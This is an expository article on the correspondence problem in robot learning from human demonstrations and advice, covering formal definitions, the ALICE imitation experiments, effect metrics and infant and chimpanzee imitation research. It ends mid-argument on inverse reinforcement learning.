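# The correspondence problem in learning from human demonstration and advice

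## Demonstrations, advice and the need for a mapping

People teach robots and software agents mainly by demonstrating a task while the machine records them, or by giving advice, such as instructions, corrections or praise. The machine cannot act directly on either. A person works with a hand and sees with two eyes, for example, while a robot has motors and perhaps a single camera on a stand. A person or a learning algorithm must therefore determine which of the machine's states and actions count as equivalent to the human's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, and they call a relation that pairs these states and actions a correspondence.

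Suppose a robot arm, the *learner*, has a gripper with two flat fingers. A person, the *teacher*, picks up a cup from the kitchen counter and puts it on a shelf while a camera records the movement. The arm then tries, but sets the cup down too close to the right-hand end of the shelf. The teacher says, "More to the left."

The teacher's hand movements need translating because the teacher gripped the cup with a thumb and four fingers, while the robot's arm has only two jaws. What the teacher saw also needs translating. The teacher looked down at the cup from head height and glanced up at the shelf, but the robot's camera may view the counter from the side, with the cup's handle out of sight. The teacher's words need translating too, since they don't specify a motor, a distance or when to begin. In the experiments of *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), for example, participants corrected a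 robot in ordinary language, with requests such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left".

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the arm, it might list the joint angles and the positions of the cup and the shelf. An *action* is something the agent can do in one step, such as moving the gripper a centimetre forward or closing it. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Policies often involve chance, so a policy is usually written as $\pi(s,a) = \Pr(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward function* defines the task by giving states or actions a numerical score. For the cup task, it might give 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for breaking the cup.

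In *reinforcement learning* the agent searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Formally it maximises the expected sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the policy $\pi$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The search can be slow, and with a real arm and real cups it can be expensive. A teacher shortens it.

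*Imitation learning* means learning a policy from a teacher's demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides it into two branches. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train the policy to output the action the teacher took in each recorded state. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour, then looks for a policy that scores well on it.

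Both branches need a correspondence before they can start. In behaviour cloning, the learner copies the teacher's action, but a squeeze with five fingers is not among the arm's possible actions. A reward for having the cup on the shelf carries over between bodies more easily than finger angles do, but the arm still has to recognise a cup on a shelf in its own camera images. Osa and colleagues give a general formula for imitation learning in which the learner picks the policy that minimises $D(q(\phi), p(\phi))$, a measure of the gap between the teacher's behaviour $q$ and the learner's behaviour $p$, where $\phi$ stands for the features used to describe behaviour. The formula makes sense only if the same features exist on both sides, so whoever chooses $\phi$ also chooses much of the correspondence, knowingly or not.

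Some set-ups avoid most of the correspondence problem. When an expert pilot flies a model helicopter by remote control and a program learns aerobatics from the flight, the pilot's commands are already helicopter commands. In the cup example, the teacher used a hand, so there are no arm commands to learn from. The teacher and the arm differ in *embodiment*, meaning the body, the sensors and the set of possible actions.

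### Showing and telling

Putting the cup on the shelf was a *demonstration*, and saying "more to the left" was *advice*. This distinction follows *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2021) that defines advice as teaching signals a teacher can give "without executing the task". The distinction does not depend on the channel, since a camera can pick up both a demonstration and a pointing gesture, which is advice.

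A definition was needed because researchers used the terms inconsistently. Some classed demonstrations as advice, and "feedback" could mean either a rating of what the learner did or a correction of it. *Evaluative feedback*, such as "good" or a press on a red button, rates the learner's action but leaves the learner to find a better one. A correction also indicates what the better action was. An instruction names an action before the learner has tried anything.

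Advice also varies in how much it depends on context. "Never lift a full cup by the rim" is general. It includes the conditions under which it applies, and a teacher can state it in advance. "More to the left" is contextual, since it has no meaning outside the situation in which the teacher said it. It is also a correction, so it refers to an earlier action. The arm has already let go of the cup when the teacher speaks, so the advice is about where the arm placed the cup, not about the gripper's current movement.

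Demonstration is harder to distinguish from advice when the teacher steers the robot with a joystick. Najar and Chetouani point out that one can regard the joystick commands as a continuous stream of instructions, which would make them advice. They distinguish the two by how much control the teacher has. The robot always executes a joystick command, but it can respond to an instruction by doing something else. Joystick control therefore counts as demonstration, because the teacher is carrying out the task through the robot's body.

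Demonstration and advice also place different demands on the teacher. To demonstrate a task, the teacher needs continuous attention and a body or control device capable of performing it. A person with limited mobility may be unable to lift the cup to the shelf but still able to say where it should go. Demonstration is better suited to fast, continuous movements, because speaking takes time.

### Where naive copying fails

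The simplest correspondence is for the gripper to copy what the hand did. This often partly works, which is one reason the problem is awkward.

A human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), while many-fingered robot hands have 6 to 24 that motors can drive, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The gripper in the example can only open and close, though the arm can carry and turn it, so much of the hand's motion has no counterpart. Another survey, *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), notes that different human motions can become the same robot command and that some have no feasible robot version.

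*Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less often robots succeed when the mapping is too simple. People wearing a phone on a headband performed household tasks with their hands, and software turned the recordings into trajectories for two-jaw grippers on two robots. The team tested two versions that each placed the jaws by a single rule, adapted from earlier systems, which in effect treated every grasp as a pinch between thumb and finger. Another version first recognised which of six types of contact the person had used, five grasps and a push, and then applied a rule specific to that type. The team replayed the same demonstrations on objects new to the recogniser and changed only the rule. The specific rules succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, and the two single rules in 16 and 15.

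With one trial for each combination of object, robot and method, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is informative. The single rules did about as well on real pinches but worse on grasps that do not resemble a pinch, chiefly holding something against the side of a finger or wrapping the hand around a handle. Copying every grasp as if it were a pinch is a correct mapping for only some behaviour. No rule could have prevented some of the failures. The team concluded that one robot missed wrap-around grasps because its gripper could not open wide enough. The same limit could arise when a teacher holds the cup around its body.

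A larger experiment in *ART* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It started from maps of where a person would touch an object. People tend to touch a broad patch of surface, often on one side, while a gripper with two rigid jaws needs a matched pair of contact points. The robot succeeded in 58.3% of real trials when it used the human contact maps directly, and in 86.5% when a neural network first converted the maps for the gripper.

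Behaviour cloning from images links movements to what the camera shows, so the learned movements depend on the camera's position. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, tested this with a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that maps camera images and a verbal command to robot actions. In simulation, a model trained on images from one camera position succeeded about 65.3% of the time. When they rotated the camera by 15 degrees, keeping the whole scene in view, success fell to 6.3%. On a real arm, a model trained from five camera positions picked up a cup and put it in a bowl 68.3% of the time, but only 23.3% of the time after the same rotation.

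Their explanation is that the images are in the camera's frame of reference, while the actions are in the frame of the robot's base. A network trained on one view can learn the conversion between these frames without representing it separately, but the conversion becomes wrong as soon as the camera moves.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found a similar drop in another simulated benchmark, from 91.1% to 16.8%, across a mixture of changes to the camera's distance, position and angle. They had blocked the robot's wrist camera, whose view would have stayed the same, so a robot with a working wrist camera might be less affected.

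In both experiments, the view changed because the robot's own camera moved. The change from a teacher's view to a robot's is usually larger. A camera on the teacher's head moves whenever the teacher looks around, and a human hand fills part of the picture and often hides the contact that matters.

Copying assumes that the learner should reproduce what it perceives. Najar and Chetouani use the instruction "turn left" to show how advice breaks that assumption. A teacher who says this wants the robot to turn left. If the robot played the sentence back through its loudspeaker, it would faithfully copy what it perceived but fail to do what the teacher wanted.

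A learner given spoken advice must work out which movement the words ask for. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a system that converts spoken corrections into a fixed form. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes an axis (vertical), a direction along it (negative), a size ("more") and a time window. "More to the left" gives a direction and, at best, a hint of the size, so the learner must infer the timing from context.

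Even a direction such as "left" is ambiguous. It could mean the teacher's left, the robot's left or the left of the shelf as one faces it, and these differ when teacher and robot face each other across the counter. In a user study reported in *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), people switched between such frames of reference in the middle of a task, often without signalling the change. People also have this problem with each other. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) includes an exchange in which one player tells another to go right and the two stop to work out whose right is meant. They agree, but at the next instruction the second player goes the wrong way because each has switched to the other's perspective.

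### Where the term came from

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn introduced the framework in a 1998 workshop paper on mapping between dissimilar bodies. They had animals in mind as much as robots. Their later account, *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, discusses dolphins that imitate human trainers. The dolphin wiggles its pectoral fins when the trainer waves bent forearms, and raises its tail when the trainer raises her legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn outline the problem as finding and carrying out actions with one's own body that lead through subgoals corresponding to those of the observed behaviour. They also expressed it mathematically as a relation between the states and actions of two agents.

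They insisted that an imitator has to choose how to match a demonstrator even when their bodies are similar. If someone facing you raises her left arm, you can raise your left arm or, like a mirror, your right. If she picks up a brush, you can pick up the same brush or another of the same type. Each choice assumes a different correspondence, and the movement alone doesn't determine which one to use.

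For two decades, the correspondence problem was discussed mostly in research on imitation. Najar and Chetouani extended it to advice in 2021, arguing that interpreting a raw signal such as a word or a gesture is the same kind of task as interpreting a movement. They suggested that one could treat the interpretation of all teaching signals as a single problem. Akash and colleagues still use the term in 2026, presenting their system as an answer to the problem and citing *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's 2001 article.

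### Three questions about any mapping

Suppose the shelf holds two other cups, and somebody rearranges them between the demonstration and the arm's attempt. The arm could move its cup the same distance and direction as the teacher did, put it at the same spot on the shelf, or put it in the same place relative to the other cups. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues worked through these options for blocks on a table. If the starting layout and order of moves are the same, all three options give the same result, so a single demonstration cannot show which one the teacher meant. If the layout changes, the learner generally cannot satisfy all three.

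A designer can write the mapping by hand, for example by assigning a fixed meaning to each button or spoken command. Najar and Chetouani see two drawbacks: each new task then needs an expert programmer, and teachers lose the freedom to use the signals they prefer. Alternatively, the learner can work out the mapping from data, which raises the question of what data could reveal it.

It can be hard to tell from the result whether a mapping is wrong. If the cup falls, the cause may be the mapping or clumsy control. Akash and colleagues could trace the fault to the rule for placing the jaws because they had kept everything else the same. Success can mislead as well. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn stress that a match always depends on an observer's judgement, and different observers attend to different things. If the only criterion is that the cup is on the shelf, the arm succeeds even if it leaves the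 handle facing the wall when the teacher had taken care to turn it outwards.

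## A formal definition of correspondence

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe every agent, whether a person, a dolphin or a robot arm, by the states it can be in and the elementary actions it can take. They also count events that happen to an agent, such as hearing a kettle click off, as a kind of action.

Write $X$ for the learner's states and $\Sigma$ for its elementary actions, and write $Y$ and $\Delta$ for the teacher's. A star marks the set of all finite sequences, so $\Sigma^*$ contains every string of actions the learner could carry out. A correspondence consists of a relation between states, $\Phi \subseteq X \times Y$, and a relation between action sequences, $\Psi \subseteq \Sigma^* \times \Delta^*$. Each is a set of pairs that count as equivalent. Together they must satisfy one condition:

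$$\text{if } (x,y)\in\Phi \text{ and } (s,t)\in\Psi, \text{ then } (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi,$$

where $xs$ is the state the learner reaches by carrying out $s$ from $x$, and $yt$ is the state the teacher reaches by carrying out $t$ from $y$. In words, corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states.

Suppose $\Phi$ pairs a hand around a cup with jaws closed on a cup, and $\Psi$ pairs the teacher's lift with the arm's lift. The states after the two lifts must then also form a pair in $\Phi$. If the cup always slips out of the jaws, the designer has to give up one of the original pairs or accept that a cup in the air corresponds to a cup on the floor.

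*Like Me?* states the same idea algebraically. It treats each agent as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states, and the correspondence as a partial relational homomorphism, roughly a mapping that preserves how actions lead from state to state.

### Sequences, gaps and multiple matches

The definition relates sequences of actions because the learner may need several actions to do what the teacher does in one, or the reverse. For example, a person may reach for a cup and grasp it in one smooth motion, while a robot arm may have to open its gripper, move forward and close it. A relation between single actions could not match the person's one motion to the arm's three.

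A correspondence may also be partial. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the example of a robot that copies a person's wave by matching angles at the shoulder and elbow. The mapping works for waving but does not cover legs, which the robot might not have.

Each state or action also doesn't need exactly one partner. If two arms have different numbers of joints, their movements can't be paired one-to-one in any simple way. The teacher and the robot may each have several ways to raise a cup to shelf height, and a correspondence can link all of the teacher's ways to all of the robot's. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007) later wrote such links between joints as matrices in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*.

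### The error measure

The correspondence problem is to find a correspondence and act on it. In the formal version, the learner first divides the teacher's behaviour into $k$ action sequences $t_1, \dots, t_k$, which take the teacher from a starting state $y_0$ through states $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The learner then needs relations $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, a starting state $x_0$ that corresponds to $y_0$, and corresponding sequences $s_1, \dots, s_k$ of its own that make the total error as small as possible:

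$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big).$$

The *error measure* $d$ quantifies how far each piece of the learner's behaviour is from the teacher's. It can compare states, actions or both, and the choice determines whether a psychologist would call the result mimicry, emulation or goal matching. The number $k$ is the *granularity*. When $k=1$, only the end result counts.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn illustrated this with chess pieces in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*. They ignored the game itself and treated the pieces as agents with different embodiments, since each type of piece has its own set of possible moves.

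Suppose the teacher is a queen that moves from a1 up to a4, then across to d4. A knight can get from a1 to d4 in two moves via b3, but this path misses a4 by two squares, one across and one down. If it makes three moves for each of the queen's, it can reach both squares, going a1-b3-c5-a4 and then a4-c5-e6-d4. A bishop that starts on a1 can reach d4 in one move but can never reach a4, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour.

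Let $d$ be the number of columns plus the number of rows between the two pieces, regardless of the moves made. This gives the following totals.

| Learner's route | Error if only the end counts ($k=1$) | Error if both of the queen's stops count ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, a1-b3-d4 | 0 | 2 |
| Knight, a1-b3-c5-a4-c5-e6-d4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bishop, a1-d4 | 0 | 3 |
| Bishop, a1-b2-a3-b2-d4 | 0 | 1 |

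All four routes are perfect at $k=1$, but the knight's long route is the best at $k=2$. If $d$ also adds a point for each move beyond the queen's two, the knight's long route scores 4 and its short route scores 2, so the short route becomes the better of the two.

The condition on $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ plays no part in this ranking, which depends entirely on the error measure. Even the empty relation satisfies the condition, because it contains no pairs that could break it. The relation that links every state to every other state, and every sequence to every other sequence, also satisfies it, because $\Phi$ already contains whatever pair of states the two agents end up in. The full problem also asks for a corresponding starting state, which rules out the empty relation but not the all-inclusive one, under which every route on the board corresponds to the queen's.

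The condition does force a designer to be consistent. Suppose $\Psi$ pairs the queen's move three squares up the board with the knight's hop from a1 to b3, so $\Phi$ accepts b3 as a match for a4. If both pieces repeat their moves, the queen reaches a7 and the knight c5, and $\Phi$ must accept that pair too, although the pieces are four squares apart. In the three-move version, the knight lands on the queen's square each time, so no gap builds up, and the learner can reuse the sequence anywhere the board has room. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn see such reuse as the benefit of a good, detailed correspondence, such as the one between a trainer's body and a dolphin's.

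The notation gives each action sequence a single outcome from each state. This is adequate for chess, where moves have fixed results, but a real gripper may drop the cup on one lift in ten, and the condition as written does not account for chance.

### Who judges the match

According to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, the observer who judges a match may be the teacher, the learner or a third party, and their priorities may differ. In an example from Alissandrakis and colleagues, a dance pupil might aim only to reach the spot on the floor where the instructor finished. Most dance judges would mark this down, since they watch the steps and cannot know the pupil's aim. When someone paints a wall, by contrast, the order of the brushstrokes does not matter, but paint on the floor is a fault.

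Observers also differ in what they can perceive. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn imagine a bird that learns to copy an ultrasonic dog whistle. A person could not hear the copy, and so could not judge it, but could compare the two sounds with equipment that lowers their pitch.

A mapping can therefore be called correct only relative to an error measure $d$ and a granularity $k$, whether stated or assumed. Choosing $d$ and $k$ takes judgement, but once they are fixed, the smallest achievable error doesn't depend on an observer's opinion, just as the bishop cannot reach a4 whatever an observer thinks.

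When a robot learns from a person, the teacher is the natural judge of correspondence, but the robot has no direct access to the teacher's error measure. For example, if a robot arm's own measure covers only a cup's position, a cup in the right position with its handle facing the wall would have zero error, even if the teacher cares which way the handle faces.

A low error doesn't prove imitation, because a knight moving at random might land on d4 just after the queen does. In *Nine billion correspondence problems*, Nehaniv (2007) therefore requires more than similarity. The learner must have registered the teacher's behaviour in order to produce its own, and the similarity must come about by design. The learner does not have to learn anything new.

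### Building a correspondence by trying

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, describe a method by which a learner builds up a correspondence while it tries to imitate. ALICE stands for Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments. The learner keeps a library, empty at first, that lists sequences of its own actions for each teacher action it has observed. The designer supplies the error measure and the granularity. In the chess version the method works like this:

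1. The learner observes a move by the teacher and looks it up in the library.
2. If the library has no entry, a *generating mechanism* proposes a sequence, which the learner stores. The mechanism is greedy: it repeatedly picks the move that brings the piece closest to the target, and stops when no single move would bring it closer.
3. If there is an entry, the learner uses the best sequence stored there.
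4. The learner also searches the record of its own past moves. When a run of two to four moves had the same overall effect as a known teacher move, it adds that run to the entry.

The last step matters most for the knight. A knight needs three moves to reach a neighbouring square, and it has to move away first, which the greedy mechanism never allows. Suppose the queen goes from a1 to a4 to d4, with distance again measured as columns plus rows. The greedy knight aims for a4, moves to b3 and then a5, and gets stuck one square above its target. It then heads for d4 and gets stuck on c4, so it misses both points. If it had aimed only for the end of the route, it would have landed exactly on d4. The record of past moves can help the knight escape this, because three moves made for other reasons may happen to add up to the queen's first move, three squares up.

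In the main experiment, a queen made 3,000 random moves, which the other pieces imitated in 300 stretches of ten. With the greedy mechanism alone, the knight covered on average less than 80% of the distance to each target, hit fewer than 20% of the targets exactly, and did not improve over time. With ALICE, it became nearly perfect, and the difference was statistically significant from about the 75th stretch on.

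Some lapses remained. Alissandrakis and colleagues suspected that the edges of the board caused them, because a stored sequence can require a square beyond the edge. When they moved the same walk to the middle of a 100-by-100 board, the lapses disappeared once the library had filled. A pair of sequences that matches in one place can therefore be useless in another, so it helps to store several alternatives for each teacher move.

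The library made no difference for the other pieces. The king and the rook imitated the queen perfectly with the greedy mechanism alone. The bishop, which can only reach squares of one colour, was already getting as close as it could. ALICE can find sequences that the generating mechanism misses, but only ones that the imitator's body can perform.

Changing the error measure affected the routes more than the scores. When distance was the sum of the column and row differences, a king kept roughly to the queen's path. When it was the larger of the two differences, the king strayed from the path but still reached every stop. In the main experiment's setting, changing the measure had no significant effect on the scores, which recorded how close a piece came to each stop but not the route it took.

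### Robot arms

The same group then tried ALICE on simulated robot arms that move in a plane. In *Do as I Do*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn had a three-jointed arm demonstrate by folding up anticlockwise, and scored the learner by the distance between the tips of the two arms. Learners with three and four joints did about equally well, and one with two joints did somewhat worse. When the score covered only the final position, one learner folded all its joints clockwise. The researchers had not expected this, but it was a valid match by that measure because the tip was in the right place.

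Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, compared error measures on arms that leave a trail of paint. At each step, every joint turns ten degrees in either direction or stays still. The generating mechanism produces random turns, and the library stores the better ones.

In one test, the learner's middle segment shrank to half its length over ten attempts. A learner that matched changes in the teacher's joint angles drew a smaller version of the teacher's figure, while one that matched the teacher's joint positions tried to preserve the figure's shape. Matching the paint strokes worked very poorly for arms with shorter segments, because a short arm cannot draw a long stroke in one step. It can, however, turn a joint by ten degrees as easily as a long arm can.

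None of these measures is best in general. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2003), in *Synchrony and Perception in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, conclude that each measure brings out different aspects of the behaviour. They separate *what* to imitate, which the measure partly settles, from *how* to imitate it, which is the correspondence problem. They also passed a pattern from a three-jointed arm to a two-jointed one and then to another three-jointed one. The last arm observed only the middle one, but its pattern was closer to the original than the middle arm's.

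Alissandrakis and colleagues also tested how quickly the library becomes useful. Learning was faster when the learner treated observations within 10% of each other as the same entry. It was slower when the learner also indexed entries by its own posture, because a three-jointed arm with 36 positions per joint has 46,656 postures. The teacher and learner had identical bodies in these tests, so the results are better evidence about the size of the search than about mapping between different bodies.

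Researchers continued to score dissimilar bodies against each other after ALICE. In *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) use a distance between two robot arms as the training loss, the quantity that learning minimizes.

In all the ALICE experiments, the learner's job was easier because it received the teacher's moves free of noise and already divided into pieces. A learner watching through a camera as someone put a cup on a shelf would have to work out where each action ended and the next began before it could look any of them up.

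## Which parts of the behaviour should match

A learner that has watched someone put a cup on a shelf could reproduce the arm movements, the cup's path, or only the result the teacher presumably wanted, a tidy counter. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide what can match into actions, states and goals, with states covering both the body and its surroundings. Alissandrakis and colleagues separate these two, using "states" for postures and "effects" for what happens to objects. This distinction is useful in robotics because a gripper can often have the same effect as a hand without matching its posture.

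Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a goal as a state or sequence of actions that meets some criterion. It doesn't have to be conscious, so a plant that turns towards sunlight has a goal, and an observer may attribute to a teacher a goal the teacher never had in mind.

### Four kinds of copying

Psychologists have names for the main combinations. The definitions below follow Nehaniv and Dautenhahn.

| Term | What has to match | With the cup |
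|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Actions only | The arm traces the teacher's reach and lift, even if its jaws are empty |
| Emulation | States | The cup leaves the counter and arrives on the shelf, whatever movements the arm makes |
| Goal emulation | The state that counts as the goal, usually at the end only | The arm puts the cup away, perhaps on a different shelf |
| Imitation | Actions and states, through the same subgoals | The arm grips, lifts and sets down the cup in the teacher's way |

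Researchers use these terms differently. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) uses "emulation" for any case in which an observer reproduces the results of a behaviour without its details, which covers two rows of the table. Roboticists use "imitation learning" for all four rows.

Some cases don't fit the table well. For example, a child might watch a teacher solve subtraction problems and then solve new ones. The digits differ, so neither the written steps nor the answers match, but the child uses the same procedure. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat this kind of match as a further category, program-level imitation.

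### Arms, brushes and waves

When a teacher reaches for a cup, it hardly matters whether the learner mirrors her arm or uses the same arm as she does, because both score the same on an error measure based only on the cup. When she waves, there is no object to measure against, so the learner needs to know whether she wants a mirror image.

When a teacher picks up a brush, her purpose determines whether the learner should pick up that same brush or another of the same kind. If she is clearing the table, that particular brush must be removed. If she is showing how to paint, any similar brush will do, and taking hers would interrupt the lesson. A single demonstration always involves both a particular object and a kind of object, so the learner cannot tell from the recording alone which one to match.

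When the task is a wave, a dance step or a word in sign language, the learner must match the movement itself. No object moves, so a measure that compares only objects would give a perfect score to a learner that stood still. Horner and Whiten suggest that studies of gestures have produced strong evidence of imitation in chimpanzees because a gesture has no causal result to emulate. A robot needs a mapping between the demonstrator's body and its own for such tasks, though it can sometimes manage without one when only the objects matter.

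### Infants and the head touch

Psychologists have also studied how people choose what to copy. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király published the best-known experiment in 2002. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. For one group, the adult pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. For the other, her hands were free. The infants got their turn a week later. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 69% of the infants who had seen free hands pressed the lamp with their heads, against 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. All 27 infants also pressed the lamp with a hand.

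The original researchers proposed that the infants had considered the adult's options. On this account, when she used her forehead although her hands were free, the infants inferred that she had a reason and that the method was worth copying. When she had to hold a blanket, she had no better option, so the infants, whose own hands were free, could pursue the same goal without copying her method. Gergely argues in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds can make such inferences without any notion of other people's minds.

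Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket up to the neck could distract infants from the head touch. They first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. Then they added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. Her hands were just as occupied, and for longer, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If the infants had been reasoning about constraints, few should have copied it.

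Another manipulation gave less support to the distraction account. When the demonstrator's hands were free but two red smileys were on the table, 8 of 15 infants copied, which did not differ significantly from either original condition.

In 2011, a team that included Bekkering himself offered a third explanation. Infants put their hands on the table when they bend forward, so they may copy the adult more readily when the adult's hands are on the table too. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the team's results can be explained in other ways. Beisert and colleagues' warm-up condition also counts against the third explanation, since the adult's hands were inside the blanket.

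Heimann and colleagues later found no such difference. Across two studies with 63 children, 46.2% copied when the hands were visible and 45.9% when a blanket covered them. Their experimenter did not shiver or say she was cold, and they suggest that infants may need such cues. They also waited only minutes before giving the children the lamp. In another replication they review, which included the shivering, 64.7% copied when the hands were visible and 23.5% when they were covered.

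The experiments show that infants copy an odd method when an easier one is available. Only 2 of the 41 children in Heimann and colleagues' baseline tests touched the lamp with their heads without first seeing someone do it. But the groups were too small, and the procedures differed too much, to establish that infants reason about an adult's constraints.

The inference could be useful to a robot, whether or not infants make it. A teacher who carries a cup in her left hand while holding a phone in her right gives little evidence that the left hand matters.

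### Children, chimpanzees and useless steps

Horner and Whiten varied how much 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda could see of how a box worked. A person removed a bolt from the top of the box, poked a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out food. The poke at the top was useless because the stick only hit a barrier. The chimpanzees could see this barrier in a transparent version of the box but not in an opaque one.

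Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box, and a median of 59% of their stick insertions went into the useless top hole. When they moved on to the transparent box, the median fell to 6%. The other six started with the transparent box and mostly ignored the top hole, with a median of 0%. They still mostly ignored it with the opaque box, where the median was 8%. They seem to have remembered what they had learned about the mechanism.

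Chimpanzees poke sticks into holes anyway, so they may have learned where to poke without copying how. The front door results partly answer this objection. The door could slide or lift, and each chimpanzee saw only one method. Those who had seen it lifted lifted it themselves in a median of 96% of their openings, against 33% for those who had seen it slide. However, the chimpanzees did not copy the method for removing the bolt, and most found that they could insert the stick with the bolt still in place.

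The 16 children, aged three and four, copied the useless steps with both boxes. They did so even though the experimenter left the room during their turn, a precaution she took because children in a pilot study had told her the game was about copying her. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more sensitive than chimpanzees to social conventions, and may attend differently to actions, results and goals. An experiment in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* separated actions from results by showing some subjects the movements for opening a tube without the tube opening, and others only the opened tube. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while the children often reproduced actions.

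The two boxes show why it is risky for a learner to drop steps that look useless. A robot that sees a teacher tap a jar lid before twisting it may not be able to tell whether the tap loosened the lid. Copying the tap takes only a second, and without it the jar may stay shut.

### Measuring effects on objects

A designer who decides that only the effect on an object should match can still choose among several effects. Alissandrakis and colleagues defined a set of *effect metrics*, error measures that compare how objects moved or turned. In their experiment with blocks on a table, they ignored the teacher's arm, and one of the simulated imitators had no arm, only three wheeled robots that took the place of the blocks.

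Write $X_T$ and $X_T'$ for the position of the teacher's object before and after the move, and $X_L$ and $X_L'$ for the learner's. *Relative displacement* matches perfectly when the learner's object moves by the same amount in the same direction:

$$X_L' = X_L + (X_T' - X_T).$$

*Absolute position* matches when $X_L' = X_T'$. *Relative position* matches when the triangle formed by the object and two other objects has the same angles as the teacher's triangle. A mirror version of displacement reverses the teacher's movement, so $X_L' = X_L - (X_T' - X_T)$.

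Suppose a teacher moves a cup on a counter. Positions are in centimetres, given first as the distance to the right of the front left corner and then as the distance back from the front edge. The teacher moves the cup from (10, 10) to (30, 20), beside two other cups at (40, 20) and (40, 30). In the learner's scene, the cup starts at (20, 5) and the other two are at (30, 30) and (30, 40).

| Metric | Final position of the learner's cup | Movement the arm must produce |
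|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | (40, 15) | 20 cm right, 10 cm back |
| Absolute position | (30, 20) | 10 cm right, 15 cm back |
| Relative position | (20, 30) | 25 cm straight back |
| Mirror displacement | (0, −5) | 20 cm left, 10 cm forward, off the counter |

The last row shows that a metric can pick out a target that makes no sense in the learner's surroundings. The third row is ambiguous. If only the sizes of the angles count, (40, 30) is as good as (20, 30) because it gives the mirror image of the same triangle, so the designer also has to specify which side of the other cups the first one belongs on.

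Rotation adds another choice. If the teacher turns the cup's handle anticlockwise from 0 to 90 degrees and the learner's handle starts at 180 degrees, the learner can match the *rotation* by turning the handle 90 degrees anticlockwise or match the final *orientation* by turning it 90 degrees clockwise.

Alissandrakis and colleagues also allow weighted combinations, which average the lengths and directions of the displacements. Giving equal weight to relative displacement and absolute position would put the cup at about (35, 18), which matches neither. This compromise is reasonable if the teacher wants the cup roughly in that area, but not if she wants it on a coaster.

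The designers chose the system's metrics in advance. The system extracted subgoals automatically by marking the points where an object's path or orientation changed sharply, but it did not infer which effects the person cared about.

### Does inferring the reward avoid the problem?

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to avoid the correspondence problem. A learner that had inferred the teacher's reward function would not need to match the teacher's fingers to the jaws of its own gripper, because a cup on a shelf is the same outcome whether a hand or a gripper put it there.

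For many household tasks, inferring the teacher's reward avoids much of the correspondence problem, but the teacher and learner must still share the features that define the reward. A reward for a comfortable grip or a graceful wave refers directly to the teacher's body, and the learner cannot include a feature it lacks altogether in any reward it infers.

People also act to save themselves effort. A teacher may slide a heavy pan instead of lifting it because her wrist hurts, and a learner that treats sliding as part of the goal has learned about her wrist. The head touch shows how effort affects the inference. Say that pressing the lamp costs an adult 3 units of effort with the forehead and 1 with a hand, and let $v$ be the extra value she places on using her forehead. With free hands, she prefers the forehead only if

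$$v - 3 > -1, \quad\text{so}\quad v > 2.$$

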